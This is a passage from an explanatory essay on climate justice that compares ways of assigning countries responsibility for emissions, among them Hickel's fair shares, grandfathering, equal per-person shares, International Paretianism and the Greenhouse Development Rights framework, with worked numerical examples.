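Jones and colleagues in effect use a baseline of zero, so every tonne a country emits adds to its contribution. Hickel allots every person an equal share of the emissions the atmosphere could safely take, and holds a country responsible only for what it emitted beyond its people's combined share.

Hickel takes the safe limit to be a concentration of 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide, which the world passed in 1990. People had emitted 830 billion tonnes since 1850 by then, not counting land use, so this is the budget. He divides it between countries by their average populations from 1850 to 2015:

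fair share = 830 billion tonnes × (country's average population ÷ world's average population)

Then he subtracts the fair share from the country's emissions and works out its part of the total excess:

responsibility = (cumulative emissions − fair share) ÷ sum of all countries' excesses

The United States emitted 420.4 billion tonnes against a fair share of 41.5 billion, an excess of 378.9 billion. It was responsible for 40% of the 949.6 billion tonnes that countries emitted beyond their fair shares, and the EU, including Britain, for 29%. India had used 43 billion tonnes of its 133 billion, and China 160 billion of its 189 billion, so neither had any responsibility for the excess. Hickel describes such countries as in credit and says that those that exceeded their fair shares owe them a climate debt.

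On Jones and colleagues' widest count, the American share is 17.3%. The factors in the table account for about half of the difference between this and Hickel's figure. Leaving out methane, nitrous oxide and land use raises the share to about 24%, and Hickel's data, earlier end date and consumption accounting raise it to 28%. His fair-share step accounts for the rest. It removes only a tenth of American emissions, because few of the world's people live in the United States, but it removes all of China's and India's and much of many other countries'. This reduces the total by more than a third, from 1,516 billion tonnes to 950 billion, so the American share rises.

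The figure of zero excess emissions for China is out of date. Hickel expected China to exceed its share soon, since it had 29 billion tonnes left in 2015 and was emitting about 9 billion a year. At that rate, it would have used up its share around 2019 and been about 60 billion tonnes over by the end of 2025, which is still less than a sixth of the American excess in 2015.

Hickel's result also depends on the assumption that everyone had an equal claim to the atmosphere, including in the decades before anyone thought of it as limited. His arithmetic cannot establish that assumption. If a country was entitled to more than an equal share, for example because it was already using more, its excess would be smaller. The next section discusses whether the shares should be equal.

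### "We didn't know"

The usual objection to counting emissions from 1850 is that it seems unfair to blame people for harm they could not have foreseen. Nobody who burned coal in 1880 knew that it would cause dangerous warming.

One reply is to count only emissions since 1990, when the UN's climate panel published its first report. By Hickel's figures, this would still include 45% of the carbon dioxide that countries emitted between 1850 and 2015, excluding land use, and the share has grown since. Hickel also describes an earlier calculation by Matthews, which measured each country's emissions above the world average per person. Between 1990 and 2010, the United States accounted for 32% of the excess. Starting the count in 1990 therefore helps Britain much more than the United States.

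Another reply separates blame from liability. Suppose a factory buries waste that everyone believes is harmless, and the waste later poisons a village's wells. Few people would want to punish the owner, but many would expect the factory to pay for the clean-up, since otherwise the villagers would have to. On this view, ignorance excuses early emitters from punishment but not from paying. I find this more convincing than Hickel's own reply that the industrialising countries knew they were doing other harms, such as slavery and seizing land. Those harms may create separate debts, but they do not show that anyone knew emissions were harming the climate.

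### "The emitters are dead"

The factory owners of 1880 and their customers are dead. If people can owe something only for emissions they caused themselves, no one alive owes anything for most emissions from before the Second World War.

Defenders of historical responsibility usually answer that the debtor is the state. States outlive their citizens, and governments routinely repay loans and keep treaties that earlier generations agreed to. Hickel likewise treats the nation-state over time as the responsible party, but he admits that this is harder to apply after a revolution, a secession or the end of colonial rule. For instance, he attributes 2% of the excess to Ukraine, although it became independent only in 1991.

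Under the beneficiary-pays principle, people are liable for past emissions because they keep the benefits, even if they did nothing wrong. This avoids the question of who the original debtor was. Similarly, someone who inherits a painting that her grandfather unknowingly bought from a thief may have to give it back, even though she is innocent. Under this principle, people owe no more than the benefit they received.

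In the climate case, it is hard to measure how much a country has benefited from its past emissions. Wealth and past emissions do not match closely. In the figures that accompanied Brazil's 1997 proposal, Ukraine's emissions per dollar of output were about six times those of the United States and sixteen times those of Switzerland. If duties were based on benefits instead of tonnes emitted, Ukraine would therefore owe less and Switzerland more. Some benefits of industrialisation, such as vaccines, also spread well beyond the countries that burned the coal.

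It is also unclear what to compare today's wealth with. Without the industrial revolution, Britain would be much poorer, but most people now living there would never have been born. In practice, a government applying the principle would probably look at how rich a country is now, which brings the principle close to the capability reading of CBDR.

### "We didn't choose this"

A young American can say that she never voted for a coal plant and was not alive when most of them opened. Even since 1990, children, citizens who had no vote, and people who voted against the emissions did not choose them.

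Taxpayers already pay for many decisions they did not make, including interest on debts from before they were born. They also use the roads and schools that the borrowing paid for. This reply is strongest where the benefits have lasted, so it relies on the beneficiary-pays principle. It is weaker for a poor citizen of a rich country who has gained little from that wealth, although a government can partly address this through taxes.

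The stronger reply is that someone still bears the damage if nobody accepts responsibility for it. Bangladesh had emitted 1.3 billion tonnes by 2015, while Hickel calculated its fair share as 15.9 billion. Its citizens did not choose American emissions either, and they gained far less from them. If lack of choice excuses Americans from paying, it should also excuse Bangladeshis from bearing the damage, but it cannot excuse both groups.

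A government that accepted these replies could take full responsibility for its emissions since 1990 and pay for earlier ones only up to the value of the benefits its citizens still enjoy from them. Britain would owe a large amount for its earlier emissions and Ukraine much less, while nearly all of what China owed would be for emissions since 1990.

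## Should shares start from current use, equal rights or mutual gain?

Whether a country has emitted too much depends on how much it was entitled to emit. Hickel assumed that everyone has an equal claim to the atmosphere. Supporters of grandfathering instead start from what each country already emits. International Paretianism requires a treaty to leave every state better off, in its own judgment, than it would be if the talks failed.

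### Claims from current use

Kyoto's targets largely grandfathered rich countries' emissions, but for a long time hardly anyone argued that this was fair. Bovens (2011), in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*, quotes the political philosopher Simon Caney, who wrote in 2009 that he knew of no moral or political philosopher who defended it. At best it was a concession to powerful countries, and Bovens compares that concession to a deal with the Mafia. He thinks grandfathering deserves a better defence and takes one from John Locke's theory of property.

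Locke held that people can come to own unclaimed land by working it, as long as they leave enough and as good for others and take no more than they can use. Suppose some villagers fence off large plots, some take small ones, and others prefer to work for wages. The village stops the fencing once any more would start to hurt people. The plots are unequal, but nobody wronged anyone by taking one, so Bovens sees nothing unfair in letting the owners keep them.

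He argues that countries acquired claims to the atmosphere in much the same way. Before industrialization, hardly anyone used its capacity to absorb greenhouse gases, and the first steam engine in England harmed no one in Tuvalu. Some countries came to use a lot of this capacity and others a little. When it began to run out, he argues, the world should have closed the commons, let each country keep emitting at its existing level, and had newcomers buy rights from existing emitters.

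The world did not limit use of the atmosphere in time, but Bovens thinks early users still have a claim. If fruit growers discovered that their orchards all drew on one water source that was too small for them, they would have to cut back, but few people would give everyone in the neighbourhood an equal share of the water, whether or not they grew fruit. Similarly, when the European Union divides its fishing quotas, it considers how much each country's economy depends on fishing rather than allocating them equally per person.

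Bovens opposes freezing the old shares. If Americans emitted a hundred times as much per head as Indians when the commons should have closed, he says, fixing that ratio permanently would be "bordering on moral madness". He draws on an example from the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, in which several people own wells and all but one run dry. Nozick thinks the last owner may charge a monopoly price if his well survived because he looked after it, but not if he was just lucky. Bovens concludes that a property claim can lapse when it seriously harms others and the owner's advantage isn't due to his own good management. Descendants can take even less credit, so the claims of early industrial countries weaken with each generation.

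He would weigh the early investments against four other concerns: what rich countries emitted after the limit, equality and subsistence, poor countries' room to develop, and waste. In practice, he expects rights that start very unequal and steadily converge, with rich countries helping to pay for poorer ones.

The date when the commons should have closed matters a great deal, and Bovens admits that he does not know it. He suggests that today's inequalities had roughly taken shape by then, leaving aside some emerging economies. If the date was 1990, when the atmosphere passed Hickel's safe limit, then Kyoto's base year was about right. An earlier date would help Britain at the expense of countries that industrialised later, but under historical responsibility, counting from an earlier date increases what Britain owes.

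The comparison with land is also weaker than Bovens allows. A farmer improves the field she claims, but a power company invests in its power station and does nothing to improve the air. Its owners could recover that investment if they had enough notice or received compensation, and neither requires their country to keep a large share of the atmosphere after the station closes. Meyer and Sanklecha (2017) also reject the Lockean argument in *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering*, though they defend grandfathering on other grounds.

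Knight's argument in *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering* (2013) does not rely on property rights. He argues that people who have organised their lives around high emissions suffer more when they must cut to a given level. Someone in a town without buses, for example, may need a car to keep her job. He imagines two equally rich parties, High, who emits 10 tonnes, and Low, who emits 5, who must cut their total to 10. Equal shares would take 5 tonnes from High and nothing from Low. Knight would give High 6 tonnes and Low 4, so that High still makes the larger cut but suffers less than under equal shares.

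For Knight, past emissions are only one reason for a larger share, and other reasons can outweigh it. He suggests that if High had to share with someone poor instead, the poor person might get 6 tonnes and High 4. If Low had to share with someone poor, the poor person might get 7 and Low 3. The poor person gets more in both cases, but High gets a tonne more than Low would because of his past emissions.

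This is how Knight answers Caney, who called grandfathering "perverse" and objected that it rewards rich polluters at the expense of the poor. Knight accepts that almost any benefit should go to a poor country before a rich one. He therefore uses grandfathering mainly to divide emissions among rich countries, such as Australia, which emitted 18.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person in 2009, and Germany, which emitted 9. A common limit of 6 tonnes would cut their emissions by 67% and 33%. He proposes 8 tonnes for Australia and 4 for Germany, which he describes as cuts of 56% and 44%. But going from 9 tonnes to 4 is also a cut of 56%, so his example isn't a moderate form of grandfathering. It gives both countries the same percentage cut, which is the flat rate that Brazil opposed before Kyoto.

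Axel Gosseries, another philosopher, objects that people should not be compensated for losing a privilege they ought to have known was illegitimate. If an employer stops favouring men, for example, the men can't demand compensation from the women. Knight agrees, but says that the men who lose most may have a claim on the men who lose least. That seems reasonable, and it again limits the claim to those who had the privilege. Knight's argument might be a reason for Germany to leave more for Australia, but it gives neither country much of a case against India.

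### Equal shares per person

In 1990 the World Resources Institute, an American research group, ranked Brazil, China and India among the five countries contributing most to global warming. Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi, replied in *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991). They objected that the institute had divided the credit for gases absorbed by oceans, forests and other natural sinks in proportion to each country's emissions, which gave the largest emitters the most credit.

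Suppose a country called North has 100 million people and emits 1,600 million tonnes a year, while another called South has 400 million people and emits 400 million. Nature absorbs 1,000 million tonnes of the total. The institute's method credits North with 800 million tonnes of that absorption and South with 200 million, which leaves South responsible for a fifth of what stays in the air. Agarwal and Narain divided the credit by population, which gives North 200 million and South 800 million. South's credit is then twice what it emits, so it is responsible for none of the build-up. By their figures, India had about 16% of the world's people but emitted carbon dioxide equal to only 6% of what the earth absorbed.

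*Must a Just Distribution of Emissions Shares Respect Territorial Claims* (Mathie, 2022) describes the principle behind their method: emitting uses up the atmosphere's capacity to absorb gases, and nobody has a stronger claim to that capacity than anyone else, so everyone should get the same amount.

Few governments could move to equal shares overnight. Aubrey Meyer, a campaigner who founded the Global Commons Institute in London, proposed a transition that he called contraction and convergence. The world first agrees on a limit that falls each year (the contraction). Countries' shares of it then move from their current share of emissions to their share of population by an agreed date (the convergence). A simple version of the formula is:

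country's allowance = world limit × [(1 − *w*) × share of current emissions + *w* × share of population]

The weight *w* starts at 0 and rises to 1 by the convergence date. Suppose North and South agree to halve their total emissions over 20 years and converge over the same period. North has 20% of the people, so its share of emissions falls from 80% to 20%.

| Year | World limit (million tonnes) | North's share | Tonnes per person, North | Tonnes per person, South |
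|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 80% | 16 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,500 | 50% | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20% | 2 | 2 |

Pure grandfathering would keep North's share at 80%, so after 20 years its people would have 8 tonnes each and South's half a tonne. Under convergence, South's people can double their emissions while the world total halves. But North still gets about 16 billion of the 30 billion tonnes available over the 20 years, compared with 6 billion if shares were equal from the start. Converging in 10 years would reduce North's total to 11.5 billion. A negotiator for South who accepts the principle of equality therefore still has to argue over the convergence date.

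Bovens and Meyer recommend much the same path, but they disagree about whether North is entitled to its larger share in the early years. Bovens thinks North partly earned the rights it is using. In *Just Emissions*, Caney (2012) counts Meyer among the supporters of equal shares, and on that view North is only being given time to give up a larger share it was never entitled to. If that view is right, South could reasonably ask to be paid for waiting.

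### Do people need equal emissions?

Caney considers himself an egalitarian but rejects equal emissions. One reason is that people's needs differ. Some live in cold places and need more heating, and others depend on electrical medical equipment or rely more on vehicles because of a disability. Geography also affects how much carbon people emit to meet the same need. Heating a house with hydroelectric power causes far lower emissions than heating it with coal, so two families could be equally warm with very different allowances.

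Trading only partly helps. A family in a cold country could buy allowances from one in a mild country, but it would then have less money for everything else. A better defence of equal shares is that governments are bad at judging each other's needs, and a rule that allowed for those needs could lead back to the kind of bargaining that produced Kyoto's targets. Equal shares at least require a country that wants more to justify it. They could still allow exceptions for needs that outsiders can check, such as heating during a long winter.

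Caney's second objection is that emissions have no value in themselves. People want warm homes, food and travel, and burning fossil fuels is one way to get them. An egalitarian should therefore care whether people have equally good lives or equal resources overall. Someone with a smaller emissions allowance could have more of something else to make up for it, though Caney grants that extra money can't fully replace food or health.

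He makes a similar point against the argument that the atmosphere belongs to everyone. By that argument, the minerals of the deep seabed, the fish of the high seas and satellite orbits also belong to everyone. Common ownership would justify an equal share of the combined value of all these resources, but not an equal share of each.

Some defenders of equal shares reply that dealing with emissions separately from other questions of justice is more practical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* reports the argument that climate talks would deadlock if governments first had to agree on a whole theory of justice. *Isolationism and the Equal per Capita View* argues that the supposed bad consequences of treating emissions separately either don't follow from it or aren't objections to it.

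Caney seems right about the ideal, but no institution shares out everything of value among the world's people. Without one, a poor country promised something else instead of emissions has good reason to ask what it will get and when. Allowances are also worth money wherever countries can trade them. At $50 a tonne, South's 400 million tonnes of spare absorption would be worth $20 billion a year.

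But the money would not always go where it is most needed. The law professors Eric Posner and David Weisbach point out in *Climate Change Justice* (2010) that equal shares favour countries with many people and low average emissions, which are not always the poorest countries, and that a government might not pass the gains on to its poor.

### Gains measured from no treaty

Posner and Weisbach also defend International Paretianism in that book. They argue that states join treaties voluntarily and rarely accept one that makes them worse off. A fair proposal that a major emitter refuses to sign does not help the people most exposed to climate change. They accept that rich countries should do more for poor ones, but see aid as a better tool for this than a climate treaty, whose task is already hard enough.

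A treaty can benefit the world and still fail this test. Suppose a treaty would cost North 50 in emissions cuts and save it only 30 in climate damage, a net loss of 20. South, which is hotter, would spend 10 on cuts and avoid 60 in damage, a net gain of 50. The total gain is 30, but North won't sign unless South, which is poorer and has emitted less, pays it at least 20.

This follows from the choice of baseline. Without a treaty, North goes on emitting for free, so its current emissions count as something it must be paid to give up. If North had a duty to stop harming South, it would owe the 50 whether or not it gained anything. The payment is also larger the less North cares about the damage, because the test uses each state's own valuation of its gains. A government that denied climate change would count no benefit and could ask for 50 instead of 20.

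Stephen Gardiner, who debated Weisbach in *Debating Climate Ethics* (2016), objects that this test comes close to endorsing extortion. John Rawls had already written that distributing goods according to people's power to threaten one another is not a conception of justice. If the test only describes what terms powerful states will accept, it can't show that those terms are fair.

Posner and Weisbach can answer that they mean the test as a constraint on which treaties are feasible, not as a full account of justice. The test requires only that North not lose. The gain of 30 could still be divided on grounds of justice, and South could keep all of it. The philosopher John Broome proposes something similar, which he calls "efficiency without sacrifice", in *Climate Matters* (2012). He would compensate those who cut their emissions, at the expense of future generations if necessary. He says this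 would be unjust, but recommends it because he thinks doing nothing would be worse.

Broome's version is easier to defend because it lets South pay North to save itself and still claim that North owes the money back. International Paretianism is much less plausible when a negotiator uses it to argue that South has no complaint. It also treats states' interests as fixed, although voters, courts and other governments can change what a state is willing to accept. Weisbach later replied that every country must soon bring its emissions close to zero, which leaves little room to differentiate between them. That may be true of emissions, but countries would still have to decide who pays for the cuts.

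### Baselines inside the calculations

Since governments can't agree on a principle, some researchers calculate fair shares by several methods and report the whole range. The range depends on which methods they include, so this approach is less neutral than it looks.

In *Cascading biases against poorer countries* (2018), Sivan Kartha and colleagues criticised an influential study of this kind. The study, which Yann Robiou du Pont and colleagues published in 2017, divided the emissions allowed under the Paris goals between countries in five ways and compared the results with national pledges. Kartha and colleagues examined these methods but ran no model of their own. They objected that one method, which kept each country's share of world emissions constant, was simply grandfathering, although the study had listed it as an approach to equity. Some of the other methods were partly grandfathering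 too, because they started from current emissions and moved away from them only gradually. As a result, the study made rich countries' pledges look fairer than they were.

The invented countries show how this can happen. In year 10, when the limit is 1,500 million tonnes, grandfathering gives North 1,200 million, equal shares give it 300 million, and contraction and convergence gives it 750 million. The average of the three is also 750 million, which gives half the emissions to a fifth of the people, even though it looks like a compromise. This happens because two of the three methods start from North's current use.

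*Ethical choices behind quantifications of fair contributions under the Paris Agreement* (2021), by Kate Dooley and colleagues, reviewed the wider literature. It found that many influential studies did not explain the ethical principles behind their numbers, and that some labelled methods equitable even though those methods favoured wealthy countries. Others combined indicators based on contradictory principles into a single benchmark. The review recommends that researchers state and defend their ethical choices, because every calculation of fair shares involves them.

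The two papers share several authors, including Kartha and Caney, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Kartha also helped design a rival method, which the next section covers. Still, anyone can check the main point in the formulas. It is harder to settle whether grandfathering is a fair method. *Sharing the emission budget* puts it outside the broadly egalitarian principles, while Knight derives his version from egalitarian premises. But Knight's version allows poor countries' needs to come first, unlike a formula that keeps every country's share constant.

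Robiou du Pont now calculates shares that apply at once, instead of starting from present emissions as he did before. In *Effects of emissions allocations and ambition assessments immediately based on equity* (2025), he and his colleagues argue that the usual method rewards delay, because a country that fails to cut its emissions gets a higher starting point in the next assessment. In the invented example, equal shares applied at once would give North 400 million tonnes in the first year, when it emits 1,600 million. North could not cut 1,200 million tonnes at home in a year, so it would have to pay for cuts elsewhere.

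Setu Pelz and colleagues (2025), in *Using net-zero carbon debt to track climate overshoot responsibility*, estimate how far each region's cumulative emissions will have exceeded an equal per-person share by the time it reaches net zero. A region can therefore reduce its expected debt by cutting emissions faster. They call their equal-share rule a simplification, and a different rule would change which regions are in debt and by how much.

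## How does the Greenhouse Development Rights framework work?

Greenhouse Development Rights divides up the work of cutting emissions, whereas grandfathering and equal shares divide up the emissions themselves. It excuses people below a certain income from paying for any of that work. Paul Baer and Tom Athanasiou of EcoEquity, a climate group, designed the framework with Sivan Kartha and Eric Kemp-Benedict of the Stockholm Environment Institute. They thought that the world could not stay below 2°C of warming unless poor countries cut their emissions too, and that poor countries would never agree to cuts that might keep them poor.

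The Greenhouse Development Rights framework relies on the older ideas that people have a right to development and that some emissions deserve protection because people need them to live.

### The right to development

The UN General Assembly adopted its Declaration on the Right to Development in December 1986 by 146 votes to 1, with 8 abstentions. The United States cast the only vote against. Article 1 gives "every human person and all peoples" the right to take part in economic, social, cultural and political development and to enjoy the results.

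A people's interests can conflict with those of individuals within it. For example, a government might build a dam for its people's development and flood a village whose residents also have a right to development. The Declaration supports the villagers by making the human person the "central subject" of development, but it also supports the government by giving states a right and a duty to set national development policy.

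A person's claim is primarily against her own government, because Article 3 gives states the main responsibility for creating the conditions for development. But those conditions are international as well as national, and states have a duty to cooperate, though the text doesn't specify which state owes how much to whom. Developing countries have tended to read this as a duty on rich countries to help them, while rich countries have tended to stress what each government owes its own citizens.

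A General Assembly declaration does not bind states, and lawyers disagree about whether the right to development has since become law in some other way. Supporters point out that governments, including the United States, reaffirmed it by consensus at a UN conference in Vienna in 1993. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, a binding treaty, also contains it. The commission that oversees the Charter found that Kenya violated the right by evicting the Endorois, a community of herders, from their land. Sceptics answer that a regional treaty binds only its members, and that nobody can enforce a right against other countries without knowing what each one owes.

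In *The Greenhouse Development Rights Framework* (second edition, 2008), Baer, Athanasiou and colleagues define the right to develop more narrowly and precisely. They cite the climate convention's language on sustainable development, but hold that the right belongs to people, not to nations or economies. It is a right to a modest but dignified level of well-being, and no one below that level should have to pay for climate action. As poorer people's incomes rise, better-off people must cover the extra cost of supplying them with clean energy, but the framework does not oblige anyone to raise those incomes.

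### Subsistence and luxury emissions

In "Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions" (1993), the philosopher Henry Shue discussed proposals for a single treaty on all greenhouse gases. Economists liked the idea because governments could make cuts wherever they were cheapest. Shue objected that the cheapest cuts might come from people who depend on the emissions, such as poor rice farmers, while others went on driving for pleasure. He argued that it is unfair to make some people give up necessities so that others can keep luxuries. Agarwal and Narain had made much the same distinction two years earlier.

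An economist could reply that drivers can pay the farmer to change her methods, leaving both better off. That works if she gets the money and can refuse the deal. Baer and colleagues worry that a government might take energy away from communities that lack the political power to resist or get compensation, then sell the emission permits abroad.

Shue's distinction is hard to apply because the same activity, such as a car journey, can be a luxury for one person and a necessity for another, and a treaty could not realistically examine every case. Baer and colleagues therefore use income as a substitute, exempting emissions from consumption up to a certain income, whatever the person consumes.

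### From incomes to a share of the burden

The 2008 edition sets this income level, called the development threshold, at about $7,500 a year per person at purchasing-power parity, which converts currencies by what they buy locally instead of at market exchange rates. The figure builds on an estimate by the economist Lant Pritchett that people typically reach acceptable levels of things like primary schooling at about $16 a day, or $6,000 a year. Baer and colleagues add 25% because governments often use a similar margin when they exempt low incomes from tax or classify people as nearly poor. They projected that about 31% of the world's people would be above the threshold in 2010.

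A country's capacity is the total income its people have above the $7,500 threshold. Someone with an income of $17,500 adds $10,000 to it, and someone with $5,000 adds nothing. Everyone gets the same exemption, as in an income tax with a personal allowance.

A country's responsibility is its cumulative emissions, minus those from consumption below the threshold. Baer and colleagues count carbon dioxide from fossil fuels since 1990, though they accept that an earlier start year is defensible. To avoid calculating emissions for every income group in every country, they assume that emissions within a country are proportional to income. If 40% of a country's income is above the threshold, 40% of its emissions count toward its responsibility.

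This exemption changes countries' shares substantially. *The Right to Development in a Climate Constrained World* (Baer, Athanasiou and Kartha, 2007), the first edition of the report, used a threshold of $9,000. With that threshold, India had only 0.3% of the responsibility, though it had produced 3.8% of the world's emissions between 1990 and 2005. China's share fell from 13.8% to 6.6%, and the United States' rose from 23.7% to 37%.

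The last step combines the two measures into the Responsibility and Capacity Index (RCI), a country's percentage share of the global burden:

RCI = (*a* × share of world responsibility) + (*b* × share of world capacity)

The weights *a* and *b* add up to 1, and Baer and colleagues set each at 0.5. They later found that Kirk Smith and two co-authors had published the same general idea in 1993, and they credit him on their project's website, Greenhouse Development Rights.

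The table gives the published results from the 2008 edition. Each figure is a share of the world total.

| | Population, 2010 | Capacity, 2010 | Responsibility, 2010 | RCI, 2010 | RCI, 2020 | RCI, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.5% | 29.7% | 36.4% | 33.1% | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| EU (27 countries, with UK) | 7.3% | 28.8% | 22.6% | 25.7% | 22.9% | 19.6% |
| China | 19.7% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.5% | 10.4% | 15.2% |
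| India | 17.2% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 2.3% |

These projections use 2007 forecasts of growth and energy use, so the same formula would give different results with today's data. They still show how a country's duties change as it grows. China's share nearly triples over twenty years because more of its people pass the threshold, and no one has to negotiate moving it from one list of countries to another.

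Baer and colleagues ranked countries by the average cost for each person above the threshold, and the ranking fits poorly with the climate convention's lists. Singapore came fourth, although it is not in Annex I and so had no Kyoto target, while Ukraine, which is in Annex I, came 106th.

### A worked example

Suppose there are only two countries, X and Y. X has 100 million people, half of whom have incomes of $5,000 a year and half $17,500. Y has 50 million people, who all have incomes of $37,500. Since 1990, X has emitted 4.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and Y has emitted 22.5 billion.

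| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | $1,125 billion | $1,875 billion |
| Income above $7,500 per person | $500 billion | $1,500 billion |
| Share of capacity | 25% | 75% |
| Emissions that count | 2 billion tonnes | 18 billion tonnes |
| Share of responsibility | 10% | 90% |
| RCI with equal weights | 17.5% | 82.5% |

All of X's capacity comes from its richer half, 50 million people who each earn $10,000 above the threshold. The income above the threshold is 44% of X's total income, so 44% of its emissions count. In Y, each person earns $30,000 above the threshold, and 80% of the country's income and emissions count.

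A negotiator for X might prefer to use its average income, which is $11,250. That is only $3,750 above the threshold, so X's capacity would be $375 billion and its share 20% instead of 25%. Fewer of its emissions would also count, and its RCI would fall to about 14%. These figures are lower because averaging subtracts the poorer half's shortfall below the threshold from the richer half's income above it.

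Baer and colleagues give a starker example with two countries, Fairland and Unfairland, which each have a million people and an average income of $5,000. Everyone in Fairland earns $5,000, while in Unfairland 99% of people earn $1,000 and 1% earn $401,000. Judged by average income, neither country has any capacity to pay. If capacity is calculated from individual incomes, Fairland's is still zero, but Unfairland's is about $3.9 billion, all of it belonging to 10,000 very rich people. Baer and colleagues say that national averages let such people "hide behind the poor".

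The exemption is equal in income but not in emissions. Baer, Fieldman and colleagues (2008) say in *Greenhouse Development Rights*, a journal article on the framework, that it treats every global citizen identically, and everyone does have the same $7,500 of income exempt. But in the example, each dollar of income in Y comes with three times as much carbon dioxide as in X, so the exemption covers 90 tonnes of past emissions for each person in Y and only 30 tonnes for a better-off person in X. One defence is that the exemption protects a standard of living, which takes more carbon to reach in some places, as Caney points out about heating. Still, a country that could have cleaned up its power stations and did not gets a larger exemption as a result.

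The method also cannot distinguish between low and high emitters with the same income in the same country. In an illustration where climate action costs 1% of world income in 2020, an American on $60,000 would pay $921 a year and a Swede on the same income $414. The difference reflects how much carbon their countries emit, so an American on that income who cycles to work would still pay $921.

### The forecast inside the allowance

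A government could meet its obligation with money. If all countries paid into one fund, each would contribute its RCI share of the total cost. Baer and colleagues calculate that if the total were 1% of world income in 2020, or $944 billion, the United States would pay $275 billion, the EU $216 billion, China $98 billion and India $11 billion. These payments would be 1.5% of national income for the United States and 0.2% for India.

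The alternative is a national limit on emissions, as under Kyoto. The formula for it is:

country's allowance = its projected emissions − (its RCI × global cut)

The global cut is the difference between the world's projected emissions for a given year and the limit for that year. Suppose that, without an agreement, X would emit 500 million tonnes in some future year and Y 1,000 million, and the world limit is 900 million. The global cut is then 600 million tonnes. X is responsible for 17.5% of that, or 105 million, which leaves it an allowance of 395 million. Y is responsible for the other 495 million and may emit 505 million.

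If the limit were only 100 million tonnes, the global cut would be 1,400 million and Y's part of it would be 1,155 million, which is more than Y emits. Y's allowance would be minus 155 million, so it would have to eliminate its own emissions and also pay for 155 million tonnes of cuts in X. Contraction and convergence can never produce a negative allowance. Baer and colleagues once supported that method but gave it up because they thought the remaining carbon budget was too small for equal shares to give poor countries room to develop.

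In their calculations for real countries, the United States would emit about 6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 and owe a cut of 4 billion, which leaves an allowance of about 2 billion. It could make only about half of the cut at home, even with a very ambitious programme. China would owe 1.4 billion tonnes of cuts and could make them all at home, while other countries would pay for about 1.3 billion more on Chinese soil. The EU's allowance would drop below zero around 2022. (These figures are conversions from tonnes of carbon, the unit in the report.)

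Each country's allowance therefore starts from a forecast of what it would emit without an agreement, so the framework does not rest on entitlements alone. International Paretianism uses the same kind of baseline, but under Greenhouse Development Rights a country must subtract its share of the cut without compensation.

Governments have a reason to exaggerate their forecast emissions. If X persuades others that it would emit 600 million tonnes instead of 500 million, the global cut rises to 700 million, but X's part of it rises by only 17.5 million. X's allowance therefore goes up by 82.5 million tonnes, all at Y's expense. If Y added 100 million to its own forecast, it would gain just 17.5 million. The countries with the lowest RCI, which are mostly poor, gain most from each exaggerated tonne. The index uses projected incomes, so a forecast of faster growth would also raise X's RCI, which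 partly limits the incentive to exaggerate. X would therefore gain more by overstating its future emissions per unit of income than by overstating its growth.

Even with honest forecasts, the framework favours countries with high emissions. Suppose two rich countries have the same population, income and past emissions, but one has just closed its coal plants. They have the same RCI, so they owe the same cut. But the country that kept its coal plants has higher forecast emissions, so it gets a larger allowance. This rewards current emissions, much as grandfathering does.

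Baer and colleagues admit that baselines are "impossible to accurately forecast" and expect governments to try to manipulate them. But they argue that negotiators always judge a proposal against what their countries would otherwise do, whether they say so or not, and that publishing the forecasts would at least open them to scrutiny. This is a good description of how governments bargain, but a less convincing argument that forecasts are unavoidable, because a rule of equal shares per person can set allowances without them.

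A stronger reply on the project's website is that the framework divides an effort rather than atmospheric space, because hardly any space is left. On this view, one can only measure an effort against what would have happened without it, and an allowance doesn't show how much a country deserves to emit. But a country with a high forecast can still sell allowances or avoid buying them, so the forecast is worth money however the allowance is interpreted.

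Paying into a fund would avoid part of this difficulty, since a country's bill would depend on its RCI and not on its own emissions forecast. Someone would still have to estimate the total bill, and the fund's managers would need forecasts to judge whether a power plant they paid to close would have closed anyway.

Baer and colleagues also make an assumption about future "no-regrets" cuts, which are emissions cuts that pay for themselves, such as those from better insulation. They subtract all of these cuts from the emissions forecasts of Annex I countries but only half from those of other countries, which face more obstacles in making them. They call the one-half figure crude and say its effect is small, but it means that the Annex I list, which they want to abolish, still affects the result.

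### Where to set the threshold and the weights

Rich countries could object that a threshold of $7,500 a year is too generous, since it exempted about two-thirds of the world's people, including many who can afford small luxuries. Poor countries could say it is too low, because it comes to about $20 a day, which would count as severe poverty in Europe. Baer and colleagues concede that the level is somewhat arbitrary and that countries would have to negotiate it. They insist only that the usual international poverty lines of $1 or $2 a day are far too low, because people well above them still face malnutrition and high infant mortality.

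The Greenhouse Development Rights framework uses income to measure development because income tends to rise with health and schooling, shows who can pay, and roughly indicates how much people consume and emit. The framework's creators concede that income is a poor measure because it leaves out health, education, safety and political freedom.

In the example, having a threshold matters more than its level. Without one, X's RCI would be 27%. A threshold of $5,000 reduces it to about 20%, and one of $10,000 to about 15%. The American share was 34.3% in the first edition of the report, which used a $9,000 threshold, and 33.1% for 2010 in the second, which used $7,500. We can't tell from this comparison how much the level matters for real countries, because Baer and colleagues also changed their income data and formula between editions.

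The weights matter most to countries whose capacity and responsibility differ. X would bear 25% of the burden if only capacity counted and 10% if only responsibility did. By the published figures for 2010, the United States would bear 29.7% if only capacity counted and 36.4% if only responsibility did, so it would prefer less weight on responsibility. The EU would prefer more, because its share would fall from 28.8% to 22.6%. China's share would hardly change with the weights.

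Baer and colleagues do not claim that equal weights are the only correct choice. The weights in effect set the balance between the blame and capability readings of CBDR, and a value of 0.5 favors neither. They could also have made the index more progressive, so that a person's millionth dollar counted for more than her ten-thousandth. That would shift more of the burden to rich countries and rich people.

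### Whose poverty counts, and how much

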